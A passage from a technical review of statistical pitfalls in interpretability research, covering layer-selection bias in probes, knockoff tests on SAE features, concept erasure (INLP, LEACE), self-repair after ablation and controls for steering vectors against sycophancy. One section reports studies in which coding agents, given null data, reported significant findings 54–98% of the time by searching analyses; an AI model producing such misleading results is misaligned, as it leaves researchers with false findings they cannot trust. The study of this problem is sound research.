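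Acharya and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They probed 12 layers in each of 16 language models, with about 800 examples per task, and chose the layer for each part of the data using the other parts. The ordinary best-layer accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the accuracy from this method, depending on the task. They had more test examples than the smallest EEG data set, and their validation and test words came from the same list, whereas the EEG study's smallest test set consisted of four particular people. They note that the probes used to choose a layer for one part had been trained partly on that part, so the true bias may be slightly larger.

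*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, with AUROC differences of +0.005 and −0.026 on two models. However, it used a setting fixed at eight dimensions for the comparison, not the best of all the settings, so these differences don't measure how much a search would have inflated the score.

Selection bias ranges from trivial to large enough to reverse a conclusion. It is largest when many candidates have similar true scores and there are few independent test examples.

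### Nested selection

Nested cross-validation removes the bias by keeping the choice of layer away from the data that supply the final score:

1. Set aside part of the data as the outer test set.
2. Use cross-validation within the remaining data to compare every layer and setting, and choose the best.
3. Train a probe with that choice on all the remaining data, and score it once on the outer test set.
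4. Repeat with other outer test sets and average the scores.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used this procedure on 444 programming tasks, with 50 random outer splits. The inner cross-validation chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, layer 33 in 8, and five other layers in the rest. The average score therefore describes the whole procedure of choosing a layer and training a probe, not layer 30 alone. The variation in the chosen layer is also a reason not to claim that information about correctness resides in any one layer. The 50 outer test sets overlap, so their results are not independent.

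When a researcher has separate data sets for testing, one round of cross-validation is enough. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, then used the chosen layer on every test set.

The data used to choose a probe's layer should match what a user of the probe would have. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much AUROC a probe loses when medical statements are not in textbook language. The average loss was 0.095 with a separately chosen layer for each case, 0.080 with one layer chosen for its average over all styles, and 0.160 with a layer chosen on textbook language alone. All three figures came from the same held-out facts, but only the 0.160 loss applies to someone who has no examples of the other styles.

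A layer can perform poorly even when it is chosen on validation data rather than test data. For two of the lie-detection probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama 3.3 70B, selection on validation data led to layers 4 and 5, where the probes were close to chance on most of the stress tests. The researchers used role-play data to choose layers 22 and 36 for the main results, and also reported results for the early layers.

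### Knockoffs

SAE features often overlap. If one feature responds to praise and another to the word "superb", both will correlate with positive reviews, and testing them one at a time will not show whether the second adds information beyond the first. *Model-X knockoffs* test whether a feature helps to predict the label given all the other features, while controlling the FDR.

The method pairs every feature with a synthetic variable called a knockoff. The knockoffs are random, but swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The researcher generates them without looking at the labels, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real features contain. Constructing them requires a model of how the features (X) are distributed, which is why the method is called model-X knockoffs.

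The researcher then trains one classifier on the features and knockoffs together. For feature j, the score W is the absolute weight of the real feature minus the absolute weight of its knockoff. If the real feature adds nothing, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method selects every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

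(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the method must select at least ten features or none at all, because the numerator is never below 1.

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied this method to an SAE with 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia-70M. The labels were the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at a target FDR of 0.1. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally extreme negative scores. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations.

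There are good reasons to doubt both halves of this conclusion. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model, but an SAE feature is exactly zero on many inputs and positive on the rest. One of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A Gaussian knockoff has the same average and correlations as the real feature, but it is almost never exactly zero and is often negative. The FDR guarantee requires that swapping a feature with its knockoff be undetectable, and here the swap would be easy to notice. The paper says the method does not assume normality, which is true of knockoffs in general but not of knockoffs made from a Gaussian model.

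The actual FDR is therefore unknown, and may not be above 10%. One could estimate it by generating artificial labels from a few of the real features and counting how many of the other features the method selects.

The preselection is less of a problem for the FDR because it did not use the labels. But it kept only 1.6% of the SAE's features and favoured the most active ones, so the 25% does not apply to the SAE as a whole. A rarely active feature that responds to sarcasm might have been very informative but been left out of the test. The test might also have selected a feature only because it correlates with a discarded one, since it takes only the other 511 features into account.

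The claim that the unselected features are noise is a mistake. A feature for dates or French words may be real but have nothing to do with film reviews. If two features carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds much once the other is known, so the method may select neither. Others may have effects too small to detect with 4,096 sentences. The paper is also wrong to suggest that the features with the most negative scores are "actively misleading", since the method relies on useless features having negative scores half the time.

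Some of the supporting evidence is circular. The selected features' average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, but Enkhbayar had selected them for having a high W. The reported classifier accuracy of 77.4% was measured on training data. Knockoffs are generated randomly and the paper uses only one seed, so another seed might produce a somewhat different list of features.

Even a correct list of features would show only which ones are associated with the label, not which ones affect the model's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg to select features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. In one example, the model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected features barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the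 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterward as an illustration. Across their experiments, though, features selected by estimating the effect of an intervention had larger effects on new prompts than features selected by correlation.

### Choices that nobody counted

Correcting for multiple tests requires knowing how many were run, and papers often leave some out. Suppose a researcher tests a steering vector with every combination of three prompts, two metrics and three steering strengths, for 18 tests in total. If the vector does nothing and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one is significant at 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Trying more random seeds until one gives a significant result raises this probability further.

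The problem can arise even if the researcher runs only one test. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) summarises the "garden of forking paths" argument that a p-value is invalid if the data influenced the choice of test, because other data would have led to another test. A researcher who looks at the activations, notices a pattern in layer 20 and tests only layer 20 has in effect searched all the layers.

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows how much unstated choices can affect a result. It re-examines a method that finds attention heads responsible for social bias and ablates them. The original description did not say how many top-ranked heads to consider, and was unclear about a reference vector used to score them. Under two reasonable readings of the vector, the method selected two sets of ten heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, with only two heads in common. Ablating one set barely changed the rate of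 unfair answers, from 0.762 to 0.775. Ablating the other raised it to 0.873, with a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.016. A researcher who tried only one reading could have reported either no effect or a harmful one, depending on the reading.

The choice of control can be just as arbitrary. When Alam ablated random sets of heads from the same layers, the unfairness rate ranged from 0.641 to 1.000. A paper that used a single random control could have reported any value in that range.

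Steering strength is especially easy to tune without counting the values tried. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the researchers chose weak, intermediate and strong settings for each model and layer based on the overall quality of the steered outputs. This leaves open how many strengths they tried. They repeated the analysis with a second random seed and found broadly similar but not identical concepts.

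In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. OLMo 3 32B answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they added the vector at layer 0, but 37.7% of the time at layer 6. They report that they chose layer 0 for the main experiment after seeing the results of a wider sweep. For some comparisons, they chose the settings on two seeds and scored them on the third, which is a better test, though three seeds are very few.

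Readers can discount a result if they know how many analyses were tried. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks trained on fluid flow, describes a second analysis that might explain why its method failed on some seeds, but excludes it from the verdict because it gave each seed two attempts. Braun avoided a correction for testing several layers by fixing one statistic in advance.

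If researchers have kept a record of what they tried, a permutation test can repeat the whole search on each shuffle of the data. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) studied 192 attention heads in Gemma 4 31B. Four heads that mattered for tasks such as copying strings of bits were all among the 38 that scored highest for copying words in English text. The probability of this would be 0.0013 if the four had been drawn at random. But Bektursun could also have used two other ways of scoring the heads, or a cutoff of 30 or 50. Using the best combination of scoring method and cutoff for each shuffle raised the p-value to 0.013.

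The p-value of 0.013 is still significant, but the shuffles kept the four successful heads fixed, so it does not account for the choice to leave out a fifth. Five heads ranked first or second in importance on some task, and the one left out ranked 114th for copying words. Counting it as a miss raises the original p-value from 0.0013 to about 0.006, before any allowance for the other scores and cutoffs.

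Another remedy is a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. But the choices are hard to list. ForkSCOPE cites a study in which many teams analysed the same social-science question, and the choices that its organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) re-analysed ten published papers and found that many of the choices that mattered most received little or no discussion. In five of the papers, an explicit claim that some choice did not matter did not hold on the paper's own data.

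Coding agents, AI systems that write and run their own analyses, make it easy to try many combinations. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some corrected for multiple tests, but the corrections did not solve the problem because the agents had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

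*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two agents a fixed hypothesis and told them to choose, among defensible analyses, the result that best supported it. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, but both increases were within the margin of error. How much an agent searches for a favorable result seems to depend heavily on the task and the instructions.

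Researchers can reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random subsets of the data. They then calculate λ, which is how often the agent chooses the original analysis when that analysis looks at least as favourable as it first did, divided by how often the agent chooses it overall. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the original p-value by λ corrects it for the agent's selection, so with λ = 2.4 a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.048. In simulations, this brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method corrects only for the agent's own choices, because rerunning the agent doesn't reproduce a person's decision to rewrite the prompt after seeing the results.

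## Does removing a direction show whether the network needs it?

A probe cannot show that a network uses a property. According to Belinkov, this is because researchers train the probe separately from the network, so the probe's score does not depend on what the network later does with the activations.

The usual next step is to ablate the probe's direction w while the network runs and measure how far task accuracy falls. If w has length 1, the ablation replaces each activation h with h − (h · w)w. A large drop in accuracy supposedly shows that the network needs the property, and no drop supposedly shows that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the property from the layer.

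### The refit check

*Refit the Probe* gives a simple counterexample to that assumption. Suppose y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the network stores it twice, so h = (y, y). A probe with w = (1, 0) reads y perfectly. Removing that direction leaves h′ = (0, y), so the old probe gives every statement a score of zero, but a new probe with w = (0, 1) still reads y perfectly. If the later layers read only the first number, the network fails even though y is still in the activation. If they read only the second, accuracy stays the same even though the network needs y.

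A new probe trained on the ablated activations can often still recover the information that the ablation was meant to remove. *Refit the Probe* tested this on five kinds of small network, including transformers and the recurrent design Mamba, with four random seeds for each. The networks learned to track whether a string of bits had an odd number of 1s so far (Parity), the result of a series of reorderings of three objects, or how deeply a bracket was nested. Refitted probes recovered their original accuracy in every case the paper lists for this check. In a separate run that removed one direction from each of the 60 networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of them.

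The paper concludes that neither a large drop nor a small one shows whether the network needs the property. That is right, but a large drop does show that the later layers depend on that particular direction, provided that removing random directions does not cause a large drop too.

### Removing every direction a linear probe can find

If one direction is not enough, a researcher can keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

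1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project out the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

After 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can use.

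In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested what BERT needs by using INLP to remove a grammatical property from its final activations and measuring how often it still identified the word at each position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
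|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase endings | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect phrase endings well, but removing that information didn't lower performance, so BERT apparently doesn't use it at that point. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with only 4 for the random control, which is good evidence that BERT uses it.

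Elazar and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that grammatical relations are also important. They removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions, so almost everything was destroyed. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but it fell by 82 when they removed random directions instead. In a second experiment, BERT had to predict words it could not see. The nominal number of directions removed was 820, more than there are dimensions, and accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal.

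Another of their controls gave the correct label back to the network and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully when broad parts of speech had been removed, but only to 73.8% when grammatical relations had been, which suggests that removing grammatical relations also destroyed other information.

*Refit the Probe* applied INLP to two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on Parity. It measured the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the original margin over chance. For example, if accuracy falls from 98% to 64% and chance is 50%, the relative drop is 34/48, or 0.71. The average relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba. Removing random subspaces of the same dimension gave relative drops of only 0.024 for Pythia and 0.013 for Mamba.

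These averages come from four seeds each, and Pythia's had a standard deviation of 0.35. The erasure was also incomplete, since refitted probes fell to chance before the limit of 256 directions in only 4 of 16 cases across both models and two tasks. The paper treats the drops as lower bounds on what complete erasure would cause, but that assumes none of the drop came from losing other information.

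### Making the control fair

Deleting many directions does harm even if they are chosen at random. A random 256-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains, on average, a third of an activation's squared length. On the bracket task, deleting such a subspace gave Pythia a relative drop of 0.418, compared with 0.918 for deleting the probe's directions. The 0.918 figure would therefore be misleading without the random control. Steering experiments also use random directions as controls, to test whether an effect is specific to a concept.

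Matching a random control to the probe's dimension may not be enough, because the probe's directions may carry more of the activations' variance than random ones do. For single directions, *Refit the Probe* also used random controls whose variance was within about 20% of the probe direction's. None of these had a relative drop above 0.004. For whole subspaces, it matched the controls only on dimension.

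The opposite problem arises when activations vary too little along the probe's direction. Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. To ablate the direction in the original activations, they must also divide each of the probe's weights by that coordinate's standard deviation. If the weights are (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 10 and 0.1, the direction becomes (0.1, 10), which points almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies, so ablating it changes very little. For pretrained Mamba on Parity, activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the 0.02% drop from ablating it was uninformative.

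The probe and the ablation also have to use the same vector. Mamba's code returns a block's output and the running total from earlier blocks separately, and the activation after the block is their sum. A researcher who probes only the running total is reading the activation from one block earlier. *Refit the Probe* found that the running total and the sum differed by 31% of their length in the middle of the network and by more than 90% at either end.

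### Erasure in one step

INLP needs many rounds partly because the direction a probe uses is usually not the best one to remove. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean activation. This holds for any convex loss, including the logistic regression loss. Replacing each activation with its class mean never raises a linear predictor's average loss. If the means are all equal, the predictor gives the same output for every input after this replacement, so its original loss could not have been lower than that of a constant guess.

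In the example with h = (y, y), the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which still differ. Projecting out the direction of (1, 1) makes both means zero. So with two classes, one projection is enough if it removes the difference between the means. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection of this kind made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to predict as repeated INLP did, and changed the rest of the space less.

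LEACE equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible:

1. Subtract the overall mean and "whiten" the activations, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated.
2. Find the part of each whitened activation that lies along the directions correlated with the labels.
3. Undo the whitening for that part, and subtract it from the original activation.

For two classes, this simplifies to

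h′ = h − [v · (h − μ) / (v · δ)] δ

where μ is the overall mean, δ is the difference between the class means, and v = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE uses v to measure how much to remove, but subtracts along δ. Ordinary ablation measures and subtracts along the same direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a standard form of steering used to delete a concept is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero and are already whitened.

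To remove part-of-speech information from BERT's representations, LEACE reduced their dimension by 17, while 20 rounds of INLP reduced it by 360. Removal had its largest effect at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods give different answers about where the information matters most. The LEACE result is easier to attribute to parts of speech because LEACE removed far fewer dimensions.

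Erasing a property at one layer may not keep it out of later ones. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* therefore erases the property at each layer in turn, passing the changed activations on to the next.

Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the prediction loss of LLaMA-13B from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension left it at 0.66. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.26, so the estimated importance of a property depends heavily on the method. For Pythia-6.9B, the loss after LEACE was 3.57, worse than the 2.66 from guessing words by frequency alone. Missing part-of-speech information can't fully explain that, since guessing by frequency ignores context. The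 erasure probably also pushed the network into states it does not handle well.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

In the earlier example, positive reviews are at two opposite corners of a square and negative reviews are at the other two. Both class means are at the centre, so LEACE changes nothing, and a curved boundary can still classify every review correctly. Even a straight line can get three corners right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, and tests its erasures with both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

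A classifier can also recover a property from part of a data set when it can't do so from the whole. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies from many professions, where a classifier might still recover gender among the nurses.

Hiding a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the activations may be impossible in practice. *LEACE* conjectures that it requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

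### How reliable are these interventions?

The refit check is also limited, because a new probe can learn to rely on information that the network's later layers, whose weights are fixed, don't use. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) instead trained "validation probes" on separate, unaltered activations and applied them to the altered ones without retraining.

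They studied how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The intervention should change BERT's information about whether the subject ("boy") is singular, but not its information about the other noun ("keys"). *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changes the first, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes the second. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure.

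When a property with two values is removed, completeness is 1 minus twice the distance between the probe's probability and 0.5. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after the removal, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

In BERT's final layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activation towards the opposite value, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83 on the same measures. Nonlinear methods that also push the activation towards the opposite value were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but less reliable in later layers.

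This is a good reason to try swapping a property's value as well as deleting it. But the comparison may be biased against deletion. Every English subject noun is singular or plural, so no validation probe is trained on activations without grammatical number, and its output on such activations may mean little. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the problem lies in the idea of a "nullified" activation.

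### When an ablation seems to do nothing

Suppose an ablation switches 9% of a network's answers between right and wrong, some each way, and lowers accuracy by 0.5 percentage points. With 400 independent questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points. The drop is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from a gain of 2.4 points to a loss of 3.4, so the data can't rule out an important effect.

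An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains that the researcher has to choose and justify the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data. If this margin is 2 percentage points of accuracy, the researcher runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is that accuracy falls by at least 2 points in one test, and that it rises by at least 2 points in the other. Rejecting both at the 0.05 level shows that the effect is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, not the 95% one, lies entirely between −2 and +2.

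| Questions | Drop (points) | Standard error | 90% interval for the drop | Larger p-value | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | 0.16 | Inconclusive |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 0.006 | Equivalent |

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used such a test to compare linear and nonlinear probes on ten language models. The score was a correlation, and the margin was ±0.03. With ten models, even an average difference of zero would pass only if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 0.05.

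Some researchers report the smallest margin that their data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for AUROC by adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimated distance from 0.5. In the example with 2,500 questions, the margin would be about 1.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin calculated from the data shows only which effects the study excludes, not that the remaining effects are negligible. The paper treats the result as inconclusive when the margin is wide.

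### Compensation after ablation

A network may normally use a component even if ablating it barely changes the output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's *direct effect*, which is what its output adds directly to the predicted word's score, with the *total effect* of ablating it, which includes any changes in later layers.

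When researchers ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before. Late layers of another type, which normally lower the score of the leading word, lowered it less. The total effect of the ablation therefore greatly understated the layer's normal contribution.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, but replacing its output with its output on unrelated text lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

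Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Language models divide the final activation by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Ablating a head often makes the activation smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number. Suppose the correct word's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation reduces the divisor by about 2%. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, a drop of 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

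They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, at least where one component carries a signal and later ones oppose it. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect. They then varied the strength λ of those neurons' true-or-false signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component supported the correct answer. The support was close to a straight line:

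E(λ) = a + γλ

If a = 1 and γ = −3, the component's support is −2 normally and +1 when the signal is absent. The component was responding to the signal all along, though it looks like a backup that switches on after the ablation. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at other strengths fairly well.

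Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their links to words such as "true" and "false", so the high share with negative slopes may not hold for other components or tasks. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, so its importance seems to vary with the setting.

Researchers can detect compensation by repeating the ablation while holding all later components at their original outputs. If accuracy falls much further than in the ordinary ablation, the later components were compensating. This test can miss a component that affects the output only through later ones, because those are frozen. It can also miss a backup that already supplies enough of the signal by itself, and such redundancy also makes it hard to identify a single explanation. Ablating the suspected backups together with the original component tests for both cases.

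## Is a steering effect specific to the intended concept?

A steering experiment adds a direction instead of removing it, and tests whether the output changes in the way the direction's label implies. If adding a vector labelled "honesty" makes a language model contradict its users more often, the model may have become more honest. But it may only have become more contrary, or the vector may have disrupted it enough to change many of its answers.

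### Building a steering vector

The usual method, contrastive activation addition, starts with pairs of texts that differ in one concept. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a pair might be the same question with an honest answer and with a flattering one. For each pair i, the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. The average of these differences, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector v:

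dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

v = d̄ / ‖d̄‖

While the model writes its answer, the researcher adds cv to the activation at each position, where c is the strength.

Averaging cancels much of what varies from pair to pair but keeps everything the pairs have in common. In one set of pairs used in *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), the text with the intended behaviour always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". A vector built from such pairs may promote the word "No" as well as the intended concept.

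### Control directions

Luo and colleagues compare a steering vector with three families of control directions:

| Family | How to build a direction | What the steering vector shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw every coordinate at random | The effect is larger than an arbitrary push produces |
| Main subspace | Randomly mix the eight directions along which activations vary most | The effect is larger than a push along the network's most active directions produces |
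| Shuffled labels | Flip the sign of each dᵢ at random, then average | The effect depends on which text in each pair had the concept |

The p-value comes from the usual permutation formula, with the control directions in place of the shuffles.

A steering vector can outperform random vectors without outperforming vectors built for other purposes. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered a Qwen model to change verbs from present to past tense. The intended vector produced 54% of the effect of a reference intervention, and random directions of the same length produced about 18%. But several other structured directions of that length produced 61% to 67%. A Llama model steered to translate English into Spanish did respond selectively to the intended vector. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for ready-made personas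 changed sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose.

### Matching the dose

A comparison with control directions is fair only if they are applied at a similar strength. The simplest way to do this is to give all the added vectors the same length. But a network may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others, so a random vector of equal length may have almost no effect.

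Luo and colleagues instead match how much each direction disturbs the model's output on unrelated, neutral prompts. They measure this with the KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next word before steering (p) and after it (q):

KL = sum over words of p × log(p / q)

It is zero if steering changes nothing. Let κ be its average over the neutral prompts. For small c,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

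where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction. A behaviour score s changes by about c(v · ∇s), where ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v · ∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

With κ fixed, the effect depends on how well v lines up with the behaviour, relative to how much v disturbs everything else.

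Suppose vᵀFv is 0.5 for the steering vector and 0.02 for a random direction. At equal length, the steering vector disturbs the neutral prompts 25 times as much. Reaching κ = 0.1 takes a strength of about 0.63 for the steering vector and 3.16 for the random direction. A comparison at equal length would therefore give the steering vector an advantage unrelated to its label.

For every direction, Luo and colleagues searched for a steering strength that put κ between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the sycophancy scores. The match holds only for prompts like the neutral ones. It also holds only at that dose, because the effect per unit of √κ changed as they increased the strength.

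### The SteerCheck audit

In their main experiment, Luo and colleagues steered the language model Qwen3-14B against sycophancy at layer 28. On 128 questions, the steering vector raised the model's score for the intended answer, relative to the alternative, by 4.23 on average. They then tested 320 directions from each of three families, 960 interventions in all. They had set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance, with Holm's correction across the families.

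| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions with a larger effect than the vector | Corrected p-value | Directions with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The vector had a larger steering effect than every random direction but a smaller one than four of the shuffled directions, so it failed the second comparison. It would have passed at the more common threshold of 0.05.

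An earlier run had only 100 directions per family, too few to get a p-value below the 0.01 threshold whatever the results. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, and Holm's procedure multiplies the smallest of three p-values by three, so the smallest possible adjusted p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03. Getting below 0.01 takes at least 300 directions per family.

Holm's correction was stricter than the claim required. If a vector has to beat all three families, requiring each comparison to pass at 0.01 already limits the false positive rate to 1%. Without the correction, 100 directions could have been just enough, since 1/101 is about 0.0099. The shuffled comparison would still have failed, because its uncorrected p-value was 5/321, or 0.0156.

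The advance plan also required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.5, which did not beat any of the families. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often this second test would detect a real effect, so they do not treat its failure as evidence of no effect.

### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

The last column of the table gives the share of directions whose cosine similarity with the steering vector was at least 0.5. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Random directions were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, but a quarter of the shuffled directions were far from perpendicular.

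Suppose each difference dᵢ has a part of length 3 along a direction that all the pairs share, and a part of length 4 in a random direction perpendicular to it. With 100 pairs, the ordinary average has a length of about 3 along the shared direction and 0.4 perpendicular to it. Flipping signs at random before averaging reduces the shared part to a typical length of 0.3 and leaves the perpendicular part at about 0.4. The shuffled average is only about 0.5 long, but matching the dose scales it up again, and its cosine with the shared direction is typically 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, positive or negative. More pairs would shrink both parts of the shuffled average equally, so the typical cosine would stay the same.

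*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of cancellation in ordinary steering vectors. The differences for individual pairs had similar lengths in every data set, but the length of their average varied widely, depending on how closely their directions agreed.

Luo and colleagues predict the spread of the cosines from the pairs alone:

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖)

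where u is the direction of the average difference. In the example, A is 3/5. For the sycophancy vector, A was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of data set, model and layer, that standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

The resemblance does not make the test invalid, since any permutation test includes some shuffles close to the original labelling. The p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, swapping the two texts in any pair does not change the distribution of results. But because of the resemblance, failing the test does not show that directions unrelated to the steering vector reduce sycophancy as well as it does. The four shuffled directions that beat the steering vector had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it.

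The effect also levels off as directions approach the vector, which left the vector little room to outperform them. Directions with a cosine near 0.3 to the vector had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.9 had 97%. Random directions at the same dose averaged 26%. Luo and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. The comparison supports the claim that direction matters, but not the claim that only this vector works.

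### Positive controls

A failed test is hard to interpret unless a real effect could have passed it. Luo and colleagues checked this by building directions whose cosine with ∇s, the direction in which the sycophancy score rises fastest, was known. Under a somewhat different rule, with 100 controls per family, the audit detected directions with a cosine of 0.20 but not 0.15. The actual steering vector's cosine was 0.154, so the audit might have missed a real effect of this kind.

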